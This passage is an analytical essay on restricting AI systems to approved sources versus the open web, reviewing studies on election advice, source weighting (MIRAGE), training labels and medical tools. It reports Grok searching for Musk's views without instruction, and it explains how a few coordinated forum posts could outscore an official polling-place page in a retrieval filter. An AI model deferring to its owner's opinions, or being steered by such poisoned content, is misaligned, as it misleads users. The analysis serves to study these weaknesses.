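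Grok's searches did not always follow the policy either. On abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, Grok 4 looked up Musk's views, although its prompt contained no instruction to do so. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI explained that when someone asked Grok for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI has none and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company then changed the prompt. SpaceXAI has a public repository for Grok's prompts, which should let outsiders check them. But Willison found that a line xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts had never appeared in the published versions.

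In November 2026, *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced what five models searched for, found and cited when asked about US Senate races. Claude relied on Wikipedia, while Grok read *The New York Times* heavily despite xAI's earlier warnings about the media. The findings don't show how often Claude disagrees with an official body or whether it is right when it does, which is the test Anthropic's policy most needs.

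### Is the web a debate?

Mill pictured people who care about a question arguing it out, but much of the web has no such debate. When Thomas Germain made up a hot-dog-eating contest, for example, nobody had a reason to dispute it. Mill thought a belief deserves trust when anyone is free to refute it and nobody has managed to. A claim on an obscure page hasn't passed that test, because nobody has tried to refute it. In a data void, Mill's argument therefore gives an AI system a reason to look for sources but no reason to believe what it finds.

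Training text is no closer to Mill's picture, because it also overrepresents people who like to write online. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* attributes the left-leaning answers of mainstream chatbots partly to text from Reddit, whose users lean left, and from Wikipedia.

This objection is weaker on questions that informed people are actively arguing about. Toxicologists, dentists and regulators debate fluoride in public, and a system that searches widely can read what they say to one another. A developer could also tell the model to seek out a view's best opponents, but asking for "sources from all parties" is risky because, on a question like climate change, it invites the false balance that Boykoff and Boykoff found in newspapers.

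### When copies look like support

Goldman's guru problem is especially serious for the argument from total evidence. Suppose one credible report doubles the odds that a claim is true, and nine other sites copy it. The odds should still only double, because the sites would have copied the report whether or not it was right, but a reasoner who treats all ten reports as independent multiplies the odds by 1,024.

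Good's proof assumes that people know how much weight each piece of evidence deserves, and someone who misjudges this can end up worse off for having read more. This seems to me the weakest point in the theoretical case for openness, since propagandists publish in bulk to exploit such mistakes.

It is uncertain how often current models make this mistake. The AI tool that kept naming Germain over a rival claimant may have been counting pages. But the chatbots in NPR's test usually refuted the false story, so they can often recognise propaganda. A system also has to read copies to recognise them as copies. The objection is therefore a better reason to discount repeated claims than to exclude the sites that carry them.

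### The model's own preferences

A system with unrestricted sources still chooses its search terms, which results to open and what to emphasise, and the user sees little of this. If a developer used an allowlist and published it, outsiders could at least inspect one part of the selection.

An experiment before the 2026 US midterm elections shows how far two models can diverge with access to the same web. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races, three times each, with search turned on. It told them to give one name without hedging. 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that GPT chose a major-party candidate in 1,111 answers, 97% of them for Democrats, and Grok did so in 1,038 answers, 92% of them for Republicans. Most of the remaining answers were refusals.

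The models also read different sources. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a Christian conservative voter guide appeared in 39% of Grok's answers, alongside nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* that Parikh thought the choice of search terms was more revealing than the picks, because it reflects an implicit set of values.

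When the researchers turned search off and listed the candidates, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT in only 43. The change of wording may explain some of this. Still, Grok's picks seem to have depended on its search results, whereas GPT could choose without any. An allowlist of nonpartisan sites might therefore have changed Grok's answers a good deal and GPT's much less. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) also reports that the researchers noticed extra hidden instructions in some Grok requests, so the preferences may not all come from the model itself.

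Few people ask a chatbot whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that such requests made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. Convovo used the developer interface, and the consumer apps declined to answer the same question.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) found a much smaller slant in ordinary accounts, according to preliminary results. In the study, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same election questions with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and off. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. The researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone. Because the slant seemed to come from emphasis, an allowlist would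 not have removed it, and readers would not have detected it by checking every citation.

Restricting a model's sources can also leave its leanings intact. Brookings gave two political quizzes to Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network Truth Social. The chatbot cited the same handful of mostly conservative outlets whatever the question, yet it scored left of centre on both quizzes. Such quizzes are a crude measure, and many of the cited articles had little to do with the question, so the model may have had to answer from its training. But that can happen with any allowlist that doesn't cover the question, and the citations would still make the answer appear to come from the approved sources.

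## The case for weighting, labelling and user choice

Developers have options between restricting an AI system to curated sources and letting it treat all sources equally. One is to weight sources, so that the system can read a doubtful page but give it less influence than a good one. Another is to restrict sources only on certain questions, such as where to vote or how much of a drug to take, and leave disputes of value open. A third is to let each user decide which sources to allow. People often defend these ideas together, but a developer could adopt one without the others, for example by weighting sources on every question and giving users no say.

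### How one system weights its sources

Weighting can be a loose instruction in the prompt to prefer good sites, which has little effect, or it can be a formula. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that filters the sentences a search tool retrieves before they reach a language model.

MIRAGE starts with 20 retrieved passages and treats each sentence as a separate claim. A small language model compares claims from different passages and estimates whether one supports the other, contradicts it or has no bearing on it. The software also looks for rebuttals of up to eight leading claims by searching for the claim plus words like "myth" and "correction". Each claim then gets a score:

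score = ln(1 + number of supporting claims) + 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × relevance

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Relevance measures how closely the passage matches the question, with 1 for the best match. A fixed table assigns trust based on the web address.

| Kind of site | Trust |
|---|---|
| Encyclopedia ("wikipedia" or "wiki" in the address) | 0.90 |
| Government or university (.gov, .edu) | 0.80 |
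| Major news (such as *The New York Times* or Reuters) | 0.70 |
| Other .org sites | 0.65 |
| Other .com sites | 0.50 |
| Unknown | 0.40 |
| Forums | 0.20 |

The software next adds the scores of the claims to the support among them and subtracts the contradictions. It discards claims one at a time for as long as this raises the total. If the remaining claims come from fewer than two sites, or almost all contradict one another, the software withholds everything it retrieved and the model answers from its training. Otherwise the model must answer from the remaining claims and prefer those with higher scores.

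Eletter and colleagues wanted agreement to count for more than reputation. Moving from the bottom of the trust table to the top adds only 0.35 to a claim's score, while the first supporting claim adds ln 2, or about 0.69. Each further supporting claim adds less than the one before.

### Three forum posts against a county website

Suppose someone asks where to vote. The county's .gov page gives the library's address, but three forum posts say the polling place has moved to a school. All four passages match the question equally well, so each gets the full 0.30 for relevance.

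The county's claim has no supporters, so it scores 0 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. Each forum post has two supporters, so it scores ln 3 + 0.10 + 0.30, or about 1.50. The posts also contradict the county. If the small model assigns a 90% probability to each contradiction, keeping the county's claim adds 0.70 to the total and subtracts 2.70. The software discards the claim, so the model never receives the library's address.

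This is the right result if three voters each walked to the library, found a notice on the door and posted about it before the county updated its page, since they would be unlikely to name the same school by chance. But if one person wrote all three posts to send voters to the wrong place, they are only one source, and a dishonest one. The score is 1.50 either way because the formula counts supporters whether or not they are independent, which is Goldman's guru problem again.

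Giving trust more weight would only raise the number of posts an attacker needs. Two forum posts outscore the county's page at the published weight, and four do at four times that weight. A weight high enough to override a network that publishes millions of articles would also override the three honest voters. To tell the two cases apart, a system would need evidence of whether the posts are independent, such as whether they share wording or come from accounts opened on the same day.

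### How well MIRAGE worked

To test the system, Eletter and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite accurate passages so that each contained an error. One altered passage moved the International Criminal Court from The Hague to Geneva. They then asked several models questions from four existing sets and scored the answers out of 100 for accuracy and completeness. The table gives the average scores for GPT-4o-mini's answers, which averaged 75.9 without any retrieved passages.

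| Retrieved passages | Ordinary retrieval | With MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|
| All accurate | 85.3 | 87.6 |
| Half altered | 53.9 | 83.4 |
| All altered | 39.9 | 78.0 |

When every passage was false, MIRAGE rejected the search results every time, so the gain in the last row comes from ignoring them and from a prompt that told the model to be open about its uncertainty. The result in the middle row is more impressive because the system had to keep some passages and drop others.

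However, the test suited the method because GPT-4o-mini altered the passages one by one. Nothing made the false versions agree with one another, whereas a propaganda network's pages do agree. The researchers acknowledge that misinformation repeated across sources may look trustworthy to their system. They also never tested the system with only the trust table removed, so the results support comparing sources with each other but provide little evidence on whether to weight them by reputation.

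These questions were also not contested. A typical one might be who Alan Turing was, and accurate sources agree about that. But well-conducted studies of low-dose fluoride contradict each other, and a system that discards claims to reduce contradiction could remove one side of a real scientific dispute.

### Are weights a hidden list?

A low enough weight effectively blocks a site, and users are less likely to notice it than a blocklist. People can complain if a site is missing from a published allowlist, but it is harder to object to a weight of 0.40, or even to learn that it exists. Anthropic, for example, may keep some of its guidance on weighting unpublished.

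A credibility score can also be, in effect, a list of approved sites drawn up by whoever categorised them. *CRED-1* (2026), an open dataset of credibility scores for websites, combines several signals, but half of the base weight goes to a category label, which is worth 0 for "fake", 0.5 for "mixed" and 1 for "reliable". A site's popularity and age count for 5% each. When a signal is missing, its weight goes to the label, so the label largely determines the score of a site about which little else is known. Because the dataset is open, outsiders can at least inspect it.

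Crude categories also give individual pages the wrong scores. In an example Eletter and colleagues use to illustrate their method, Britannica gets 0.50, the same as any other .com site, while Wikipedia gets 0.90. In the same example, they assigned 0.20 to an invented site, biographyfacts.org, but the table's rule for .org addresses would have given it 0.65, more than Britannica.

The table would not help the parent who asks about fluoride either. The CDC and the National Toxicology Program both have .gov addresses, so they get the same score. The American Dental Association gets 0.65. The European Food Safety Authority's .eu address fits none of the rules, so it would probably get 0.40, the score for unknown sites, while a .com shop that sells water filters gets 0.50.

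A more careful table would still face the problem that a source can be reliable on one question and not on another. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment reports, puts companies' investor pages in its high-trust group alongside Reuters and the US financial regulator. A company's page is an excellent source for last quarter's revenue but a poor one for whether the shares are worth buying.

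Visible labels answer part of this objection. If an answer marks a citation as the manufacturer's own website, the reader can discount it without trusting anyone's formula. But labels only help readers who use them. In "News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions" (2022), Aslett, Guess and colleagues randomly assigned some Americans to install a browser extension that showed NewsGuard's ratings beside links. On average, the ratings had no measurable effect on the quality of the news people read or on their belief in false claims, though the heaviest readers of unreliable news did switch to somewhat better sources.

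Chatbot answers are also harder to label because one paragraph may draw on both a medical journal and a shop. Labels would have to appear beside individual sentences to be of much use.

### OpenAI's rule for competing views

A developer can also weight views instead of pages by telling the model which views deserve space in its answers. OpenAI did this in an earlier edition of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* quotes the principle as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources without imposing an editorial stance".

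Under this wording, a view must be significant and come from a reliable source. The rule would keep an answer about climate change from giving half its space to a fringe view, but would allow both readings of the low-dose fluoride studies. It works much less well when people disagree about which sources are reliable, because someone who distrusts the CDC will not accept an answer that assumes its reliability. xAI's instruction to Grok to find sources for every party avoids that problem but makes false balance more likely.

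OpenAI released the current Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and reorganised it around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and found them philosophically and practically similar, so the principle about reliable sources has probably survived in some form.

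### Training a model on labelled sources

These methods all operate when a user asks a question. During training, a developer worried about unreliable text can keep it in the corpus and label its source. Ordinary training often omits such labels, so the model receives the same input whether a sentence came from a medical journal or a forum.

Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested source labels in "Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3" (2024) by training small models on biographies of made-up people, mixed with a much larger amount of junk text. The junk sharply reduced how many biographical facts the models retained. Adding a marker such as a domain name to the start of each useful text reversed much of the loss, although the researchers never specified which marker meant useful text.

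But the junk in this experiment described so many people that each one appeared too rarely for a model to memorise. None of it was false. The models learned which source repeated its content often enough to memorise, so they might also learn readily from a propaganda network that keeps repeating itself.

Gao and colleagues moved to real web text in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They put each document's web address in front of it for most of the training, then left the addresses out at the end so the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, matched the performance of standard training with a third less text. Scrambling the addresses into meaningless codes showed that the benefit came mainly from grouping documents by source.

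The researchers could also steer the finished model by putting a web address before the prompt. Even an invented address, factquizmaster.com, improved the model's answers to general-knowledge questions. A model trained this way evidently responds to what an address sounds like, so a propagandist might benefit from picking a respectable name.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared web addresses with other labels for training text. With addresses, a model needed 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. Labels for topic, format and educational quality made no noticeable difference to training speed. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use quality scores in training, although educational quality is not the same as accuracy.

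Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested models trained on artificial languages, where the hidden features of each text were known exactly. Given short prompts, models trained with labels were worse at inferring those features than models trained without labels. With longer prompts they caught up, and they did better on other tasks. They seem to have relied on the labels instead of learning to infer the features from the text. People often ask chatbots short questions with no source attached, so this weakness could matter in practice.

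Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model believes the right source, rather than just how fast it learns, in "Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources" (2024). They gave a model extra training on made-up definitions, each with one of two random tags. Definitions with one tag matched the question-and-answer examples in the same data, while definitions with the other did not. When the model was later given new definitions without any examples, it relied more on those with the reliable tag.

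Supporters of source labels hope for this. In this experiment, however, the training data included the right answers. On a contested question, a corpus contains only what people have written, with no answers known to be right, so a model would probably learn to favor sources that agree with the rest of the corpus. It could then repeat any mistake that most of them share.

### Restricting only some questions

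A developer can leave most questions open and restrict only those on which some source has clear authority and a mistake would do serious harm. Election officials decide where people vote, so an up-to-date notice from them settles the question, however many forum posts disagree. A drug's approved label has less authority, since doctors sometimes depart from it for good reasons, but regulators have checked the dose, and a misplaced decimal point can kill a patient. The question of whether abortion should be legal would stay open, because nobody has comparable authority over it.

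AI companies have already done this for elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI had ChatGPT respond to questions about how to vote by referring people to CanIVote.org, a site run by a national association of state officials who oversee elections. OpenAI counted about a million such referrals in the last month of the campaign. Google covered a broader category, having its Gemini chatbot decline election questions in general, including harmless ones about who was running.

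A referral has an advantage over an answer written from approved sources, because the model can't misstate the page. There was good reason to worry about such errors in early 2024, when the AI Democracy Projects asked election officials and other experts to rate five models' answers about voting, and the raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate. Current models can look up the official page and quote it, so a referral now has less benefit and still requires an extra step from the user.

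Deciding which questions to restrict is the harder problem. "What ID do I need to vote?" is about procedure. "Do ID laws keep people from voting?" is a disputed question of fact, and whether a state should have such a law is partly a question of value. One message may contain all three. Similarly, the question of what dose of ivermectin treats COVID-19 depends on the disputed question of whether the drug works. A system limited to approved drug labels could correctly say that no approved dose exists, but it could not explain what the trials found.

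The category also gives power to whoever defines it. A government could classify the fairness of its last election as a procedural question and refer everyone to the election commission. A narrow rule that names the facts it covers, such as dates, addresses and deadlines, leaves less room for this than a rule about "elections".

### Letting users choose

Mill's objection doesn't apply to limits that users set for themselves, and users may know what they need better than the developer does. A nurse may want answers drawn only from the hospital's drug guide, and a historian of propaganda wants sites that most people should avoid. If users keep many different lists, nobody can change everyone's answers by gaining control of one list.

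Users can give some sources more weight as well as exclude others. Google's Preferred Sources, introduced in 2025, lets people pick news outlets to appear more often among the top stories in their search results.

Users may choose sources that agree with them. Hart and colleagues pooled 91 studies in "Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct" (2009) and found a moderate preference for information that supports existing beliefs. Goldman's novice, who can't tell which expert to trust, will also struggle to list trustworthy ones. User choice does little for the people whose dependence on experts was the original reason for restriction. Many of them will never open the settings, so the developer's default will determine which sources they get.

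AI companies differ over how far a model should follow a user's preferences. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's current spec lets users explicitly override the principles the company classes as user-level. OpenAI also warns in the spec that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse", though the model may point out information or consequences the person has overlooked. A Grok 4 prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) gives the model more latitude, allowing it to ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer to a subjective political question and look for a nonpartisan one.

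OpenAI's approach seems better suited to source lists. If a parent limits a chatbot to the CDC and the dental association, the chatbot could answer from those two and add that a federal review outside the list reached a different conclusion about higher doses. The parent would keep the restriction but learn of a reason to lift it. The chatbot can add that note only if it has searched beyond the list or learned about the review in training, so the list would have to restrict what the answer relies on rather than everything the system reads.

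## How answering from approved sources changes the answers

Researchers have begun to test what happens when an AI system answers from approved sources instead of the open web. These tests need to measure both the quality of the answers and coverage, the share of questions that the sources can answer. The study most relevant to contested questions found that restricting the sources greatly reduced coverage and made little difference to the accuracy of the answers the system did give.

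### An Icelandic service that answered every question twice

The University of Iceland runs Evrópuvefur, an information service about the EU. The government helps fund it but doesn't control what it publishes. Before Iceland's referendum of 29 August 2026 on whether to resume membership talks, Einarsson and colleagues compared two ways for an AI system to write answers. In one, the model worked from the site's archive, about 670 relevant articles that experts wrote and editors approved between 2011 and 2013. In the other, it searched the web, with a prompt to prefer reputable sites.

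The AI service had not yet opened to the public, so the researchers had a model write 287 questions based on material from the referendum debate. The questions covered policy, history, common misconceptions and the positions people were taking. The system answered each question twice, once using the archive and once using the web. Five reviewers then assessed 262 of the archive answers and 187 of the web answers against seven yes-or-no criteria, and separately flagged any cited source they thought was unsuitable.

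The web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of reviews and the archive answers in 48.5%. Reviewers saw both answers to 179 of the questions. Only the web answer addressed the question in 82 of these cases, and only the archive answer did in 8. Of the archive answers that failed, 87% included a statement that the archive didn't contain enough information.

An answer that declines the question tends to fail other criteria too, since an editor is unlikely to publish it. The researchers therefore also compared the two methods using only the reviews in which the answer addressed the question.

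| Share of reviews in which the answer… | Archive, all | Web, all | Archive, if it addressed the question | Web, if it addressed the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% | – | – |
| Was factually accurate | 71.0% | 80.7% | 89% | 85% |
| Read well in Icelandic | 85.4% | 78.9% | 92% | 81% |
| Was publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% | 87% | 72% |

Among answers that addressed the question, the difference in accuracy was small and could be due to chance. The archive answers were better written and closer to publishable, and their sources were more often relevant (78% versus 65%). But the two groups of answers cover different questions. The archive could be used only for questions experts had already written about, and those may have been easier.

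### What the extra coverage costs

These figures roughly show the trade-off between coverage and trust. Per 100 questions, a system limited to the archive would give about 43 accurate answers, 5 inaccurate ones and 52 that don't address the question. With the web, those numbers would be about 78, 14 and 8. Opening the system to the web therefore adds about four accurate answers for each additional inaccurate one.

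If declining to answer does neither good nor harm, searching the web is the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. The web is probably better for a question about EU fisheries policy, but it may not be for a question about a drug dose. The number of right answers gained for each additional wrong one also depends on the topic. In NewsGuard's audits of false news claims, searching the web seems to have added about one false answer for every true one. NewsGuard chooses claims that someone is actively spreading, whereas the Icelandic questions covered a whole debate.

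Not every restricted system would have coverage as low as the archive's, because nobody had updated the archive since 2013. Its age probably explains part of the gap, but the archive answers failed to address only 31% of the questions about the 2026 referendum itself, compared with 59% of those about people's positions in the debate and 55% of those about history. The 31% figure comes from very few reviews. A list of current websites would probably cover more than the archive did.

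The study did not test the software-enforced allowlists that AI companies sell. The web system's prompt named trusted sites, but naming them raised their share of citations only from 12% to 21% in the separate experiment described in the first section. The study therefore compares a closed archive with a nearly open web.

A system can also combine the two methods. Reviewers noticed that several web answers relied on a weaker page even though the archive had a good article on the subject. The researchers had deliberately left the archive off the web system's list of trusted sites, and they suggest adding it in the live service. The model could then use an approved article when one exists and search elsewhere otherwise.

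### What the reviewers flagged

Reviewers flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 web answers (35%) and 16 of the 262 archive answers (6%). These percentages are not comparable because reviewers could flag a web page as untrustworthy or irrelevant, but could flag an archive article only as outdated, since editors had already approved it.

Reviewers flagged 110 of the 1,088 sources cited in the web answers (about 10%), 87 of them for lack of trust. Their most common written objections were that a page came from a partisan outlet, that it was an opinion piece, and that the model had cited a second-hand report when the original was available.

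Those are good objections to a source for a trade statistic. But 83 of the 287 questions were about competing positions in the debate, and opponents' own websites are a good place to learn what they think. Reviewers flagged 27% of the citations to one broadcaster that openly opposes the EU. Even if every flag was justified, an allowlist based on them could have removed one side's main outlet from a referendum debate.

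The reviewers, whom the paper calls experts, were five social science students with a background in European affairs, and the researchers acknowledge that people with that background may seem pro-EU. The reviewers could see which method had produced each answer. There were only six answers on which two reviewers independently flagged a source, too few to show whether they would generally agree.

The seven criteria also omitted balance, so an answer could pass all of them while presenting only one side of the dispute. The researchers recommend adding a criterion to catch this. Their study covers a contested question, but it doesn't measure the harm that opponents of restriction worry about most.

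Vísir, a mainstream Icelandic news site, received eight flags, and every flag for untrustworthiness was on an opinion piece by a member of the public. A domain allowlist that included Vísir would have let those pieces in along with the site's reporting.

An open system's sources can also change for trivial reasons. The system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source, in its 287 web answers. When the researchers ran the same questions again within days for their prompt experiment, the model cited RÚV 50 times with the trusted list and 50 times without it. The main differences from the original system were the date and the required citation format. A closed archive stays the same until someone edits it, but an institution that audits an open system's sources may have to repeat the audit after even a minor technical change.

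Readers had little chance of spotting the weak sources from the writing. Web answers with a flagged source did not differ significantly from the others in readability, relevance or invented material. The flagged answers did slightly worse on all three, so a larger study might find a difference. Overall, though, reviewers considered 47% of the flagged answers publishable, compared with 81% of the rest.

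### Fact-checking with the verdict supplied

A larger study appears to show a much bigger benefit from approved sources. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to choose the rating PolitiFact gave, from "True" through "Half true" to "Pants on fire" (false and ridiculous), or answer that they didn't have enough information.

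The researchers scored the models by macro F1, which is the average of a model's scores on the six PolitiFact ratings. The score for each rating combines how often the model was right when it chose that rating with how often it chose that rating when PolitiFact had. A perfect score is 1. The table shows the four models that the researchers tested in versions with and without search.

| Model | From memory | With web search | With curated evidence | With both |
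|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Curated evidence raised scores by an average of 233% across all the models and settings. The percentage is large partly because the scores started low. For GPT-4o with search, the increase was 21%. Web search helped OpenAI's models a good deal but not Google's, which rarely cited anything. Models that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average than standard ones. OpenAI's o1, for instance, scored 0.38 from memory.

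But the curated evidence came from PolitiFact itself. The researchers had a model summarise each PolitiFact article, then added PolitiFact's verdict to the end of the summary. For each claim, software retrieved the most similar summaries, usually six, from a database of about 24,000. Those six included the summary of PolitiFact's article on that claim 98% of the time, so the models nearly always had the verdict they were asked to predict.

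The test therefore shows that models can pick out the relevant article and repeat its conclusion. This is useful to an institution that wants an assistant to report the institution's findings faithfully. But the test doesn't show that approved sources help a model work out whether a political claim is true. To test that, the researchers could have removed the verdicts from PolitiFact's articles, or replaced the articles with the documents its journalists consulted.

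Part of the gain from web search has the same explanation, since GPT-4o Search linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers even without the curated evidence. An open system can find an approved source by itself when that source is on the web and easy to search for.

The low scores from memory are also less alarming than they look. A model that correctly calls a claim false is still marked wrong if PolitiFact rated it "Pants on fire", and the choice between those ratings is a matter of editorial judgment. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact nearly 70% of the time when the only options were true and false. Their own tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may do better both from memory and with search.

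The researchers told the models to say they lacked information when none of the summaries was relevant, but the models often rated a claim even though its article was missing, and sometimes declined to rate one when they had the article. The Icelandic system usually indicated when its archive lacked the information needed, but a developer can't assume that every restricted model will.

The researchers also found that the sources the search models cited leaned left. NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of those sources as generally credible, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary of the study from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. An allowlist based on those ratings would have removed almost none of the citations and left the slant as it was.

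### Measuring accuracy by an approved source

When researchers treat an authority's verdict as the correct answer, as in the PolitiFact study, a system that copies the authority gets a perfect score no matter how often the authority is wrong.

Suppose that an authority is right about 90% of true-or-false claims, and that an open system is right about 92%, with errors independent of the authority's. The two will agree when both are right (0.90 × 0.92, or 82.8% of claims) and when both are wrong (0.10 × 0.08, or 0.8%). On a test marked against the authority's answers, the open system therefore scores about 84% and a system restricted to the authority scores 100%, even though the open system is right more often.

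A high score on a test that assumes an authority is right can't persuade anyone who doubts that authority. The assumption matters little when the authority is almost never wrong, as with the date of an election, and most on contested questions, where people often disagree about whether to trust the authority.

Niwa and colleagues avoided the most obvious form of the problem in their Japanese benchmark, which measures how well models check claims taken from AI answers. They left two fact-checking sites off their allowlist so that no page would contain a verdict, and three annotators judged each claim from the remaining pages. Evidence raised scores less than in the PolitiFact study, although the two tests use different labels and their scores are not directly comparable. With up to ten approved pages per claim, GPT-5.1's score rose from 0.55 to 0.70 and that of Anthropic's Sonnet 5 from 0.60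 to 0.71.

The correct answers still depend on the approved list. If annotators could neither confirm nor refute a claim from the approved pages, the correct answer is "not enough information". This applies to 559 of the 1,738 claims used to test the models. A model that correctly labels such a claim true, based on some other source, is marked wrong. The benchmark may therefore understate how accurately models answer from memory and overstate how much the approved pages help. It would especially underrate a system that searches the open web, because the advantage of such a system is that it can find pages that aren't on the list.

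The list's contents also matter. It includes the websites of 1,029 companies listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, which the researchers chose partly for what the companies say about their own products. Those statements can't settle whether a product works as advertised. Another 12 of the 85 questions concern nuclear energy and radiation, where the Japanese government has policies to defend, and government sites are among the approved sources. These sites made up a larger share of the sources annotators used than of the search results.

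Many of the benchmark's questions aren't contested. One example is whether drinking baking soda cures cancer, and the sources on any sensible list would support the same answer. On questions like that, Niwa and colleagues' results are good evidence about how models use approved pages. When given the exact passage that settled a claim, all six models scored between 0.69 and 0.77. When they had to find it among several pages, the scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.71, and the two commercial models did far better than the weakest open one. Even when an allowlist limits which pages a model can read, the model still has to find the relevant one.

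### Medical tools limited to vetted literature

Medicine has the most direct comparisons between restricted and general systems because many doctors already use both. The best-known restricted tool, OpenEvidence, answers clinical questions from medical literature and cites its sources. According to *OpenEvidence*, a review of the tool, co-founder Daniel Nadler says the company trained it only on material it had the right to use. This material first came from US government sources such as the Food and Drug Administration and the CDC, and later included licensed journals such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If Nadler's account is accurate, OpenEvidence combines corpus filtering with restricted retrieval, so its results can't show which of them helps.

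Two studies published in June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about the effect of answering from approved sources. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence and collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the last three with web search on. Then 149 doctors compared pairs of answers in their own specialty without knowing which system had written them.

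The researchers scored each system by subtracting the percentage of comparisons it lost from the percentage it won. Against GPT-5.5, for example, doctors rated OpenEvidence more accurate in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and equal in the rest. Overall, OpenEvidence scored +25 points for accuracy, Claude and Gemini about −2 each, and GPT-5.5 −21. OpenEvidence's highest score was +39, for the quality of its sources. Those doctors saw only the text of the answers. In a smaller group who also saw the citations, its score for source quality was +59.

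OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, ran the survey and paid the doctors, although none of the authors works for it and they planned the analysis in advance. It emailed 12,000 doctors, of whom 149 completed the survey, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. Doctors without accounts also preferred its answers on accuracy, but by a smaller margin (+23 against +34).

Researchers at NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, published the other study in *Nature Medicine*. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), they compared OpenEvidence and a similar tool from the medical reference service UpToDate with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on 500 questions from two standard tests, with AI models as judges. Peer reviewers objected that the general models had probably seen the answers to those questions in training. The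 researchers then added 100 questions based on doctors' real queries and had 12 doctors rate the answers without knowing which system had produced them. The general models again did better.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging flawed methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest. The lead researcher stood by the study. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that the doctors' ratings would tend to favour general models because those models write more fluently.

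A simpler explanation may be that the questions came from different places. Feng and colleagues note that the NYU questions came from an institution's ChatGPT system, while their own came from OpenEvidence. Doctors probably take different questions to different tools. One doctor told Spichak that they look up drug doses in OpenEvidence but take difficult cases to a general model. If other doctors do the same, each study tested the systems mostly on questions that suited the winner. This can't explain everything, because OpenEvidence also led, by a smaller margin, when doctors in Feng and colleagues' study judged answers to 187 questions from HealthBench, one of the NYU team's tests.

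A third comparison, from November 2026, suggests that the type of question does matter. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on 1,536 Chinese-language items. OpenEvidence came second overall, scoring 0.449 out of 1, just ahead of the best general model at 0.446. It came first on cases where the system received a laboratory report and had to work out what was wrong (0.447, against 0.345 for the best general model). It came seventh, with 0.363, on cases that stated the question and supplied the relevant facts. The researchers had to use OpenEvidence through its website, so the systems weren't tested under identical conditions.

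All ten systems, including the eight general models, correctly answered at least 311 of 319 multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines. A model doesn't need restricted sources to answer questions about what the guidelines recommend correctly. The systems differed in how well they applied the guidelines to a patient, and a list of approved sources does little to improve that.

Smaller studies from 2025 also had conflicting results. *Battle of the Bots* tested 15 AI tools on 126 questions about bone and joint infections. OpenEvidence and Microsoft Copilot did best, and OpenEvidence was clearly better than five of the others. In *Evaluating ChatGPT-4o and OpenEvidence for Structural Heart Disease Support*, which covered new treatments for a leaking heart valve, ChatGPT-4o was 2.5 times as likely as OpenEvidence to give a fully accurate answer. That estimate is very uncertain, since the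 data fit anything from almost no difference to a sixfold one.

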